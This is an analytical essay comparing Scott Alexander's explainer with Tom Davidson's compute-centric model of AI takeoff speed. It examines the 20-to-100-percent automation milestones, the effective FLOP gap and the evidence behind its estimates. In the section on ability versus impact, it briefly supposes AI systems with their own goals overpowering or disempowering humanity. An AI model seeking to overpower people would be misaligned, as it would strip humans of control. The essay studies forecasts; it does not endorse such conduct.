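# Astral Codex Ten's 2023 explainer of Tom Davidson's AI takeoff model

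## The blog post, the report it explains, and the terms both use

Scott Alexander published "Davidson On Takeoff Speeds" on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in June 2023. The post explains Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a long report on how quickly artificial intelligence might go from being able to do a fifth of human work to being able to do all of it. Forecasters call this period AI takeoff, and Davidson's central estimate of its length is about three years. The report has four parts, a folder of further documents and an underlying economic simulation, and Davidson advises against reading it from start to finish. Alexander's post can be read in one sitting and requires no knowledge of economics. From here on, "the explainer" means Alexander's post and "the report" means Davidson's. Alexander abbreviates Davidson's approach to CCF, for compute-centric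 framework.

*Takeoff speeds report*, the first of the long documents behind Davidson's summary, explains why the length of takeoff matters. A fast takeoff leaves little time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point of no return. It also gives researchers less time to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, a period when Davidson expects safety work to be especially valuable. Progress has less time to spread around the world, so one company or state is more likely to end up far ahead of the rest. If takeoff is slow, weaker AI systems may transform the world before the strongest ones arrive, so detailed plans made today could fit that world badly.

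### People and organisations

Scott Alexander is the pen name of Scott Alexander Siskind, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. He began blogging as Slate Star Codex in 2013 and opened its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in January 2021. The blog grew out of what Alexander, in *What is Astral Codex Ten?*, calls the rationalist community, a mostly online subculture whose members draw on probability theory, cognitive science and AI to help them tell truth from falsehood. Alexander writes regularly about AI, but as an interested outsider. In the explainer, he says he can't follow the full mathematics of the economics at the centre of Davidson's model. In 2025 he, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario forecasting how AI might develop up to 2027.

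Tom Davidson studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, taught science at a British comprehensive school and worked as a data scientist before he joined Open Philanthropy in January 2020. There he assessed arguments that AI might transform the world relatively soon, and his conclusions informed decisions about how much to spend on the risks of advanced AI. He has since worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, where he continues to publish on what happens when AI takes over AI research.

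Open Philanthropy was a funder and an adviser to other funders. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, its staff worked mainly for Good Ventures. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, mainly because it now works with many donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The report is on the renamed organisation's site, with a note that it dates from the Open Philanthropy years. In 2022, Alexander had told his readers that Open Philanthropy's forecasts deserved attention because it had $20 billion, which he guessed was most of the money in AI safety.

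Davidson built the simulation, which he calls the Full Takeoff Model, with Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch wrote the code and ran the experiments. It also made the model's public website, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes. On the site's "playground" page, visitors can enter their own values for the model's inputs and see how the forecast changes. Davidson now sits on Epoch's board, which is relevant later, when Epoch's data are used to grade his forecast. In his acknowledgements, he credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas and thanks Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky for comments on the report. Near its end, the explainer discusses the two men's long dispute over takeoff.

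### Versions and dates

On 23 January 2023 Davidson announced a draft of the report in the post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote most of the post's description of the framework. In March GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, hosted a talk by Davidson and still described the work as a draft paper. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. The explainer came out on 19 or 20 June (listings differ), and the report's page on Open Philanthropy's site is dated 27 June.

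Alexander therefore worked from the draft, whose wording differs in places from the June page. He quotes Davidson as expecting 1 to 12 months between human-level AI and superintelligence, where the June page has "less than a year". He says full automation needs 1 to 9 orders of magnitude more computing effort, where the June page gives about 1 to 8. Neither difference changes the argument much, but other mismatches between the two texts may also come from the draft rather than from Alexander's mistakes.

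Several of the draft's statements about "current" AI also described the world before GPT-4, as Alexander repeatedly notes in his footnotes. He doubts, for instance, whether it was still true in June that AI could do hardly any jobs. He keeps Davidson's January figure for the computing power used for the largest models, but notes that some estimates for GPT-4 were about ten times higher.

### FLOP, effective compute and AGI

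A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training a large AI model takes so many that researchers count them in powers of ten. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3's.

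Researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of each operation, so Davidson uses a quantity called effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 10²⁴ FLOP and the algorithms of 2020, then trains another in 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithms that get ten times as much out of each operation (the tenfold figure is Davidson's own illustration). The second run uses ten times as much physical compute as the first and a hundred times as much effective compute, or 10²⁶ FLOP in 2020 terms.

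Physical compute depends in turn on how much a dollar buys and how many dollars a company will spend. That gives three factors:

effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run

Effective compute is the product of software efficiency, the price-performance of chips and spending, so its annual growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Much of the report consists of estimating those three rates and how they change.

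The measure rests on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of compute, however enormous, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had had two to five years to experiment with it and design the training run. Better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. On this view, improving and enlarging existing kinds of AI is enough to reach human level. The model also doesn't treat training data as a separate input. Alexander states the assumption more bluntly, as a one-dimensional scale on which more effective compute means more intelligence, and refers readers who want a justification to his earlier post on Bio Anchors.

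The report defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Either a single general system or a collection of specialised ones would count. Cognitive tasks include any part of a job that somebody could do remotely or that the worker's brain does, so a plumber performs one when he inspects a leak and decides how to fix it. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the changes needed to use the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Alexander often calls AGI "human-level AI".

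### Bio Anchors, and distance divided by speed

Davidson's model builds on Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually shortened to Bio Anchors. Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used biological quantities such as the computing power of the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) with 2020 algorithms. She then projected how much better algorithms would reduce that requirement and how much the largest affordable training run would grow, and estimated when the two would meet. Her median was 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's February 2022 explainer of the forecast.

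In Cotra's model, algorithms and hardware improve at a steady pace regardless of what AI can do. Davidson added the effect of AI helping to build AI. As systems become able to do part of the work of writing software and designing chips, both improve faster, so the next systems arrive sooner and can do more of that work. In 2026, Alexander described the revision as one extra term, for recursive self-improvement. That is a fair summary, though Davidson counted two major changes in his January post. The other is that research spending rises as AGI comes closer, and this spending also speeds up progress.

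Davidson's median date for AGI is 2043, compared with the 2053 he gives for Bio Anchors using the same estimates of how much compute AGI requires. AI's help with research explains part of the ten-year difference. Davidson also allows for larger maximum spending on a training run, and for the chance that companies could use huge amounts of spare computing power to get more out of systems that fall short of AGI.

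Those are forecasts of when AGI arrives. For the length of takeoff, Davidson starts from a recipe that anyone who has planned a car journey will recognise:

takeoff time ≈ distance ÷ average speed

The distance is the extra effective compute needed to get from AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson calls it the effective FLOP gap, and his best guess is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000. The speed is the rate at which the effective compute of the largest training run grows. Davidson first does a simplified calculation in which people do the research and the spending without any help from AI. He gets an average speed of about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would last about eight years.

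Eight years is well above the headline figure because it assumes a fixed speed. If AI helps with the research, progress speeds up along the way, so dividing the distance by a single speed no longer gives the answer. The Full Takeoff Model instead calculates, step by step, how much AI can do, how much faster research then goes, and how much money comes in.

### How the explainer is built

Alexander opens with the face of Mount Everest. It is gradual and continuous, in that every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. He uses the image to correct the label "slow takeoff", which he and others had applied to the kind of progress Davidson describes. The label was meant to distinguish that progress from a sudden leap, but it suggested that there would be plenty of time. Alexander presents the post as penance for the mistake.

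By his count the model has sixteen main parameters and fifty additional ones. He picks the three questions that interest him most:

- How much more compute does it take to train AI that can do all jobs than AI that can do 20 percent of them?
- How will AI feed back into AI progress?
- What bottlenecks could hold that feedback up, and how much do they matter?

Alexander's three questions closely follow the recipe of dividing distance by speed. The first is about the distance and the other two are about the speed. He never writes out the division, so readers of the explainer alone have to work out how the three combine into a number of years.

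After presenting the results, Alexander discusses sensitivity analysis, the practice of changing a model's inputs to see how much the output changes. He stresses its importance because every number in the model is at best an educated guess. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that Bio Anchors, despite its complexity, depended almost entirely on Moore's law, the long trend towards cheaper computing power. Alexander also checks whether Davidson's model depends on a single number in the same way, mainly by trying out values in Epoch's playground.

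Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, expect powerful AI to arrive suddenly and catastrophically. Alexander places Davidson in the opposing camp at Open Philanthropy, but concedes that the model mostly assumes that MIRI's scenario won't happen, because it describes how the current kind of AI will progress and is of little use to anyone who expects a different kind to replace it.

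The conclusion returns to Everest and argues that if events are going to move faster than people expect, plans have to be made beforehand. Alexander asks in particular for clear criteria for when AI laboratories will stop to reassess safety, and warns that progress will speed up just when it becomes most dangerous. The report is a forecast, not a set of policy proposals, but Davidson's views were close to Alexander's. In a parenthesis in the January post, Davidson wrote that humanity "definitely should" choose to go slower once it has AGI.

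The chapters that follow test the explainer's claims one by one, beginning with what the three years measure.

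## What "20 percent to 100 percent in three years" measures

Alexander summarizes the forecast as about three years from AIs that can do 20 percent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AIs that can do 100 percent. Davidson forecasts the time between AI that "could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks", weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. Alexander's version is easier to remember, but a reader who takes it literally will look for the wrong events at the start and end of the three years.

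Davidson knew of no very principled way to choose those endpoints. He considered using economic growth, such as the time it takes annual world GDP growth to rise from 5 percent to 30 percent, which would be easy to measure. But AI could become far more capable while bottlenecks kept growth ordinary, so he counts tasks instead to track the capability itself.

### Tasks and jobs

A plumber does cognitive tasks when inspecting a leak and deciding how to fix it, but not when turning the wrench, which takes a body. Davidson applied the same test to moving house in 80,000 Hours' *How quickly AI could transform the world*, a podcast interview that predates the explainer. He counted working out the order in which to move the boxes as a cognitive task, but not carrying them. Driving also counted, because connecting a computer to the steering wheel and pedals is the trivial part.

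The tasks are also very small. Giving a presentation involves learning about the topic, planning, writing, checking for errors and speaking, and each of those breaks down further. *Takeoff speeds report* uses the smallest pieces, so that there is no need to ask whether AI can do half of one. It then weights each piece by pay:

weight of a task = total pay people earn while doing it ÷ total pay people earn

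The weights stay at their 2020 values because automation makes a task cheaper, which can shrink its share of the economy. In the interview, Davidson compares this to farming, which was nearly the whole economy in 1500 and is less than 5 percent of it now. Farming's present share of GDP therefore greatly understates the effect of farm machinery. Similarly, AI could take over most of the work people did in 2020 and still look like a small industry.

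Alexander keeps the weighting by value but replaces tasks with jobs. Suppose a hundred people earn the same salary and each divides the day equally among five cognitive tasks. An AI that can do one of the five tasks for everyone has reached 20 percent on Davidson's measure, but it can't do anyone's whole job. An AI that can do all the work of twenty people, and none of the work of the others, has also reached 20 percent. Only the second AI fits the phrase "20% of all human jobs", and it is probably less realistic. Open Philanthropy's page cites a 2018 finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that machine learning could automate some tasks in most occupations but could fully automate few occupations.

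At the 100 percent end, the explainer and the report differ on physical work. Alexander points out that a plumbing AI would need a robot body, however clever it was, and treats the robot as one of the things companies will have to supply before they can use what AI is able to do. The report's measure doesn't include robots at all. AI could reach 100 percent in a world without useful robots, and plumbers would still have work, perhaps with an AI directing them. A reader of the explainer could easily think 100 percent means that people have no work left to do.

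Davidson's interviewer made part of the same simplification when she asked about "human tasks", and he corrected her to cognitive tasks. The qualifier isn't hard to fit into a popular account. Rational Animations' *When will AI automate all mental work, and how fast?* (2025) includes it in the title as "mental work".

### "Readily" and "automate"

Alexander explains "can automate" as "is theoretically smart enough to automate", a looser test than Davidson's and one that *Takeoff speeds report* explicitly rejects. Davidson imagines an AI that can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format. Somebody has to produce those plans, and the office may have to reorganise first. An AI that needs a lot of this kind of work before it can do a task can't "readily" do it, because the changes have to be profitable and possible within a year.

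Dropping this condition makes the starting point earlier, because an AI would be theoretically smart enough to do a fifth of the work some time before firms could integrate it in under a year. The end point moves less, because firms need to reorganize less to use stronger systems. Going from 20 to 100 percent therefore takes longer on Alexander's definition, and the three-year figure no longer applies.

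Davidson's strict definition is one reason his takeoff is short. He told 80,000 Hours that the parts of his own work are so intertwined that he couldn't hand a fifth of them to GPT-4. In the past, people solved this problem by changing the work. When offices replaced paper records with computers, they spent decades retraining staff and getting customers used to online forms. The computers didn't need to be very capable because people had made the job easy for them. The definition's one-year limit rules out such a slow reorganization. An AI that can take over a fifth of somebody's work more or less as it stands has to understand most of that work, so it may not be far from doing the rest.

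The loose definition can also mislead a reader about the date. Alexander writes that the three years would worry him less if he were sure that AI couldn't already do 20 percent of jobs. If the test is being smart enough in theory, it was reasonable in June 2023 to suspect that GPT-4 already could, and a reader who suspected this would have expected full automation by 2026. Davidson had become less sure that 20 percent was far off, but he guessed in the interview that GPT-4, with some work on applying it, might manage 10 percent then or within a year.

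To "automate" a task, AI must also be able to do enough of it to replace the people who do it now. If an AI could perform half of all cognitive tasks, but the world had only enough computing power to run one copy, it couldn't automate those tasks, because one copy can't replace everyone who does them. If people write a billion emails a day, AI automates email only when it can write more than a billion equally useful ones a day.

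Alexander leaves this condition out of his definition, but the omission makes little difference. According to Davidson, computing power for running AI rarely holds up automation, and including it usually changes the length of takeoff by less than a year. *Takeoff speeds report* roughly calculates that running something with the human brain's computing power would cost about $10 an hour, because a chip that did about 10¹⁴ operations a second rented for $1 an hour and a standard estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second. Davidson expects the price to keep falling, though heavy demand for chips could push it up again for a while. The condition matters more if AGI is cheap to train, because there might then be too few chips to run it in large numbers.

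### Why 20 percent is worth ten trillion dollars

Davidson calls the 20 percent starting point fairly arbitrary. He thought 5 percent was too low because AI might reach it through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, that reveal little about the rest of the economy. At 50 percent, AI might already be transforming the world, so a measure starting there would miss much of the period he wanted to study.

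To turn the percentage into money, he starts from a world GDP of about $100 trillion a year. Roughly half of that pays for human labour, and 20 percent of $50 trillion is $10 trillion. The same sum gives a value for the other shares he mentions:

| Share of cognitive tasks | Value per year |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | $0.5 trillion |
| 6 percent | $3 trillion |
| 20 percent | $10 trillion |

Davidson compared these figures with estimates of the AI market at the time, which ran from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. Even the highest estimate is a fifth of what automating 1 percent of tasks would be worth, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent. Alexander objects in a footnote that AI companies may capture only a fraction of the value they create, especially when they give their products away. The objection is fair, and Davidson had anticipated it. The value AI creates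 would have to be at least five times the highest market estimate to change his conclusion.

The $10 trillion figure is rough. It is a little too high because it counts all pay, even though many tasks have a physical part that AI wouldn't do. But AI is cheap to run, would probably produce more than the people it replaced, and would speed up investment and technological progress, all of which would raise the figure. Open Philanthropy's page gives these corrections in a note but doesn't quantify them.

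Even Davidson doesn't always calculate the percentage the same way. In the interview he supposed that the world's drivers earn $2 trillion a year, and said that automating their work would be 2 percent of tasks, because $2 trillion is 2 percent of world GDP. By the report's method he should have divided by total pay, which gives 4 percent. That is close to the 5 percent he had rejected as a starting point because automating driving alone would nearly reach it.

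Alexander has the same problem when he replaces "jobs" with "the economy", first in a heading and again when he compares Davidson with MIRI. On Davidson's figures, a fifth of cognitive tasks is worth about a tenth of the economy. All human labour is worth about half, and the rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and other capital. A reader told that AI will go from 20 to 100 percent of the economy will picture a change twice as large as the report describes.

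### Weaknesses of the measure

*Takeoff speeds report* concedes that the percentage of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate comes from an economic growth model and is mostly not straightforward to measure, at least for now. Davidson also admits some risk that such measures are made-up concepts with no grounding in reality. This is a serious weakness in a forecast, because no published statistic will settle whether AI passed 20 percent last year, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about when the three years began.

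The list of tasks is another problem, because it stays fixed while new tasks keep appearing in the real economy. Davidson treats a new task as a new use for an old one that AI can't yet do. In the full version of the model, tasks that AI hasn't automated become more important as the others get cheaper, much as health care and education have taken a growing share of spending while farming's share has shrunk. That accounts for new work for people, as long as AI can't do it, but it doesn't make the percentage easier to interpret. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests that people may already have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, most of them on farms, by methods that were far from able to automate everything. If AI automates the first 20 percent of 2020's tasks in that way, it may feel like ordinary progress, and the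 remaining 80 percent could take much longer than three years.

He also notes that whether AI can do one task may depend on whether it already does related ones, which the model doesn't account for. Alexander mentions none of this, though he does warn that the model's numbers are guesses. His readers therefore learn somewhat less precisely what the forecast means, but the omission doesn't mislead them about what Davidson expects to happen.

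### What AI can do and what it has done

Both milestones describe what AI could do if organisations chose to use it. The one-year condition is about how quickly they could adapt, but they may take far longer. Davidson calls the growth of AI's abilities "capabilities takeoff" and the growth of its effects on the world "impact takeoff". He thinks impact probably matters more, but he forecasts capabilities because forecasting impact requires all the same assumptions plus several more about regulation, equipment shortages, and how much tedious work it takes to fit AI into a business.

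Davidson gives a rough guess for impact in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If AI does what its makers intend, he expects its use to grow from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent in about ten years, compared with about three years for the growth in what it is able to do. New technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, as computers and the internet did. Workers and organisations that expect AI to replace them will try to block it. People will also be slow to hand over important decisions to AI, and Davidson thinks they should be, even when the evidence indicates that it is safe.

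He isn't confident about the ten years. A company with a very strong AI might use it for AI research, where there would be fewer regulations and no customers to reassure, and release it only once it was superhuman. The effects would then arrive late and almost all at once. A superhuman AI might also be good at removing obstacles, for example by honestly persuading regulators to let it cure diseases. And if AI systems had their own goals and saw that they could overpower humanity, their effect on the world could suddenly go from modest to total.

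Alexander concludes by describing AI's impact. He writes that once an AI can perform an appreciable fraction of human tasks, millions of copies will be available almost immediately and everyone will have a super-smart personal assistant. Employers will fire a substantial fraction of the workforce, and within months, or years at most, hundreds of millions of AIs will be running every part of the economy. He acknowledges in a footnote that a laboratory might delay the release, but he doesn't mention the longer delays that lead Davidson to expect ten years.

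The firings don't come from the model either. The Full Takeoff Model assumes that people whose tasks AI has automated move to other tasks at once, so nobody is out of work until AI can do everything. This assumption adds a good deal to output. If a hundred workers are spread evenly over a hundred tasks, and AI takes over twenty tasks and does them as well as people did, the twenty displaced workers move to the other eighty tasks. Each of those tasks then gets 1.25 times as much labour, and total output rises by a quarter if the AI raises its output on its own tasks to match. If the twenty had been left without work, output would have risen only if the AI did more than the people it replaced.

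In the model, some of the people who move go to work on improving AI, so the assumption makes AGI arrive sooner. Open Philanthropy's page lists it as a limitation and says that it matters most when AI takes over whole jobs. Someone who loses a fifth of her tasks can immediately spend more time on the others, but a lorry driver who loses all of his can't immediately start designing chips. The assumption is therefore easier to defend when AI takes over tasks, as in the report, than when it takes over jobs, as in the explainer. To account for this and other missing delays, Davidson adds about 30 percent to the length of takeoff in his personal forecast.

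Most of Alexander's simplifications only make the explainer less precise, but confusing ability with impact could mislead readers about when AI becomes dangerous. Someone who remembers the end of the explainer will expect mass unemployment first. Davidson thinks that AI able to automate every cognitive task could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to, and that less capable AI might be able to as well. He gives about a 15 percent chance that AI will be able to automate every cognitive task while it still adds less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy, under a third of his estimate for the first milestone. In that case most people would still have their jobs.

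## How much more computing power full automation would need

The effective FLOP gap is the difference in training compute between the two milestones that mark the start and end of takeoff. Davidson illustrates it with the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of human abilities as a landscape and AI as a rising tide. Arithmetic and chess lie on low ground, and science and art are on the peaks. If each task takes up land in proportion to what people earn from it, the gap is how far the water has to rise to go from covering a fifth of the land to covering all of it.

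Nobody has surveyed this landscape. Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude comes from five lines of evidence, which disagree with one another.

### The upper limit

The gap can't be larger than the whole distance from existing AI to AGI, so its upper limit depends on how much compute AGI would take to train. Davidson's median is 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. He started from Bio Anchors, where the median for transformative AI is 10³⁵, and added a factor of ten because he thinks AGI is harder to build. The largest known training run in July 2022, which he believed was for Google's language model PaLM, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The distance is therefore:

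10³⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹¹, or about 11.5 orders of magnitude

AI in 2022 was far from able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks, so takeoff would start with a training run some way larger than PaLM's. Davidson doubted that a run 300 times larger, about 10²⁷ FLOP, would be enough. Starting at 10²⁷ FLOP would lower the limit to 9 orders of magnitude. He thought the true starting point was probably above 10²⁸ FLOP, which would lower the limit to 8.

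The version on Astral Codex Ten follows the same steps with different numbers. Alexander uses 10³⁵ for human-level AI and 10²⁴ for current AI. The first number is the Bio Anchors figure without Davidson's extra factor of ten. The two are 11 orders of magnitude apart, but Alexander writes "less than 12", then subtracts 3 for the limits of current AI and gets 9.

| | Alexander | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
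| Training AGI | 10³⁵ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
| Largest run so far | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Difference, in orders of magnitude | 11 (he writes "less than 12") | 11.5 |
| Allowance for the limits of current AI | 3 | 2.5 |
| Upper limit | 8 (he writes 9) | 9 |

Alexander's figure of 12 probably comes from *Takeoff speeds report*, where Davidson rounds 11.5 up. It doesn't follow from the explainer's figures, but it leads to the right upper limit. The choice of 10³⁵ hardly matters either, since Alexander warns in a footnote that the estimate has error bars of about ten orders of magnitude.

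In another footnote, Alexander notes that the report gives 7.5 orders of magnitude where he gives 12, which he thinks is just an error. He is right. The June page still gives 7.5, beside the figures of 10³⁶ and 3 × 10²⁴ that contradict it. Davidson doesn't explain the number, but it could have come from either of two places. In the long document, he extrapolates the growth in AI's economic value and gets a starting point for takeoff of at least 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 7.5 orders of magnitude below 10³⁶. A year is also about 7.5 orders of magnitude longer than a second, a ratio he uses in his evidence on task length. The error doesn't affect the rest of the argument, because the limit in Davidson's table of evidence is 9.

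### How AI improves with scale

An upper limit of 9 orders of magnitude rules out very little, so Davidson tried to narrow the range by looking at how much language models had improved as they grew. GPT-3's training run used about 100 times as much computing power as GPT-2's, and he assumed that better algorithms raised the effective increase to about 300 times, or 2.5 orders of magnitude. He guessed that an AI able to do 20 percent of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do them all, which suggests a gap of about 5 orders of magnitude.

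Alexander instead compares GPT-3 with GPT-4, which his readers in June 2023 were more likely to know. He concludes only that the gap must be bigger than the 2 orders of magnitude between them, and leaves out the guess that it would take two such steps. His figure of 2 is also inconsistent with his own subtraction, because GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4 would have taken 10²⁵, the higher estimate he had decided not to use.

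The gap depends on how much the easiest and hardest work differ, but comparing successive models shows how quickly AI improves at roughly the same kind of work, so Davidson also compared different tasks. The researcher Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated how larger GPT models would score on a range of language tests. In the simplest version, the models would pass 90 percent on the first test with about 4 orders of magnitude less compute than on the last. Davidson subtracted 1 order of magnitude because newer training methods used compute more efficiently, and added 2 because paid work varies far more than a set of language tests. This again gave him about 5.

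The differences between tasks could be even larger. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player, was about the same size as GPT-1 but took roughly 20,000 times as much compute to train. If some jobs need systems like AlphaStar while others need only a language model, the gap could easily exceed four orders of magnitude. The explainer doesn't include these comparisons.

It also leaves out task length. Bio Anchors defines "horizon length" as how much a model must process before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model with a short horizon spends a few seconds on each piece of training data, while one with a long horizon may spend months. Going from ten seconds to a month multiplies the compute by about 260,000, more than 5 orders of magnitude. If short-horizon training is enough for the first 20 percent of tasks and AGI needs long-horizon training, the gap is at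 least that wide. Davidson gives this argument little weight because he isn't sure that horizon length is a useful concept or that the two kinds of AI would differ so much in it.

### Brains

Evidence from human brains suggests a much smaller gap. Davidson estimates from three studies of brain volume and IQ, the largest with 13,608 participants, that a brain 10 percent larger adds about 4.5 IQ points. Brain volume typically varies between people by about 10 percent, and he takes its correlation with IQ to be about 0.3, so a typical difference in volume goes with 0.3 of the typical 15-point difference in IQ. His estimate assumes that the larger brain causes the higher score.

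He then extrapolates far beyond any human brain. Making something ten times larger takes about 24 increases of 10 percent, which at 4.5 IQ points each add up to roughly 110 points. That is the difference between an IQ of 45, which he guesses is too low for 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and an IQ of 155, which he guesses is enough for all of them. An AI model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much training data, so it takes about 100 times as much compute to train, which would make the gap 2 orders of magnitude.

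Davidson describes two changes that would lower the figure. People with bigger brains don't live through more experience, so perhaps only brain size should count, which gives a gap of 1 order of magnitude. If an IQ range of 70 to 125 is enough, the gap halves. Both changes together reduce it to half an order of magnitude. Alexander gives only this low end. He says the difference between "dumb" and smart humans is less than 1 order of magnitude, while Davidson's summary gives about 2 for brains overall.

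Comparisons with animals give a wider range of estimates. A human brain has about three times the computing power of a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software", which suggests a gap of 1 or 2 orders of magnitude. He also says it's "not crazy" to think rats could do 20 percent of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, which would make the gap 4 to 6. He finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, though both depend on guesses about how many human cognitive tasks an animal could do.

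All of this treats intelligence as a single scale, where a mind that is worse at one task is worse at the others too, which isn't true of computers. Davidson points out that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Alexander makes the same objection with an example better suited to 2023, when AI could already write coherent essays with good spelling, which many people can't, but still couldn't do plenty of easy jobs.

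### Jobs that are hard to split

The remaining evidence concerns the word "readily". An AI that can do part of a job may be of little use until it can do nearly all of it. Davidson imagines an economy with a hundred basic tasks. Every job requires ninety of them, and employers can't hand over part of a job until AI can do eighty of its ninety tasks. If AI learns the tasks in random order, employers will typically have to wait until it has learned almost ninety of the hundred. They then hand over parts of nearly every job at about the same time, and whole jobs soon afterwards.

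Davidson doesn't quantify this effect, but he gives it more weight than the evidence from brains. The explainer omits the effect, probably because Alexander had already replaced "readily" with "theoretically smart enough", and under that definition the difficulty of splitting up a job doesn't matter.

### Four orders of magnitude

| Evidence | Davidson's estimate of the gap, in orders of magnitude | In the explainer? |
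|---|---|---|
| AGI requirements and the limits of current AI | under 9 | yes, with different figures |
| How AI improves with training compute | about 5 | only GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
| Brain size | about 2 | humans only |
| Difficulty of partly automating jobs | smaller | no |
| Task length | over 5 | no |
| Overall | about 4 (range 1 to 8) | about 4 (range 1 to 9) |

In the long document, Davidson splits the evidence into eight factors and gives each a weight from 1 to 5. The weighted average of the four factors that have a numerical best guess is about 4. He used an adjusted version of this calculation as one input to his judgement of the overall figure.

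*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unsigned review of the draft, objects to the averaging and rates the problem's severity as high. (The reviewer may be David Schneider-Joseph, since Davidson credits him with the Moravec image that the review proposes.) The reviewer argues that the brain evidence shows only a minimum for the gap. A task can be hard for AI because it takes a lot of intelligence or because it suits humans better than machines, and comparing brains captures only the first kind of difficulty. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 and another shows that it is at least 5, then it is at least 5, and averaging them to 3.5 makes no sense. The reviewer would also drop most of the evidence from progress within single fields, such as the game of Go, because AI has already passed the best humans in some fields and barely started on others.

 

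The difficulty of splitting jobs is still a reason to expect a smaller gap. In Davidson's toy economy, employers would hand over most of their work to AI within a short period even if tasks differed enormously in difficulty. So the reviewer's argument makes a gap below 4 less likely but doesn't establish a larger number.

Alexander describes the evidence as "a lot of hand-wavy considerations like these", which is fair, since Davidson himself calls his extrapolation from IQ heroic and his takeaways "very tentative". But grouping the considerations together obscures why they differ. Comparisons along a single scale of intelligence give a small gap, while comparisons between different tasks give a large one. Alexander's remark about essays touches on this, but without the evidence from language tests and task length, his readers can't see why anyone would expect a gap of 5 or more.

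The best guess also depends on how hard AGI is to train. If AGI needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, Davidson expects a gap of 2 to 3, because there isn't room for a larger one. If it needs 10³⁸ or more, he expects 5 to 6, because a requirement that high probably means some tasks need long-horizon training. When he runs the model thousands of times with different inputs, he rejects combinations that imply AI could already do more than 1 percent of the economy's tasks. This removes many wide gaps and lowers the median to 3.3.

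### A wider gap brings AGI forward

In Davidson's model, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but also makes AGI arrive sooner, provided that the requirement for AGI stays the same. Suppose AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks once training runs reach 10³² FLOP. With a gap of six, it can do so at 10³⁰, which companies will reach years earlier. From then on, AI speeds up research and attracts investment ("wake-up" in the model), so the remaining progress takes less time than people alone would need. With a narrow gap, people have to do nearly all the work until shortly before AGI.

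In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years. Takeoff, which starts at the 20 percent milestone, would therefore begin five years later.

The June page compares the model's dates with those of Bio Anchors for three combinations of requirement and gap:

| FLOP to train AGI | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Bio Anchors | Davidson's model | Years earlier |
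|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 12 |

The last column is the difference between the dates in each row. Davidson gives 8 for the bottom row, which doesn't match his dates, so one of the three figures must be wrong. The table doesn't isolate the effect of the gap, because the requirement also changes from row to row. It does show that a very high requirement delays AGI by less than it would in Bio Anchors. Davidson concludes that avoiding AGI before 2060 probably takes both a high requirement and a narrow gap.

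Alexander comes close to this result when he remarks that a "slow" takeoff is in some sense faster than a "fast" one, because AI that improves gradually helps with research along the way. But he doesn't connect this to the size of the gap, and he gives no figures. A reader who narrows the gap in the playground will see AGI arrive later, and Alexander doesn't explain why. The reviewer found this counter-intuitive too, and advised Davidson to point it out wherever it came up.

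### How the model spreads out the tasks

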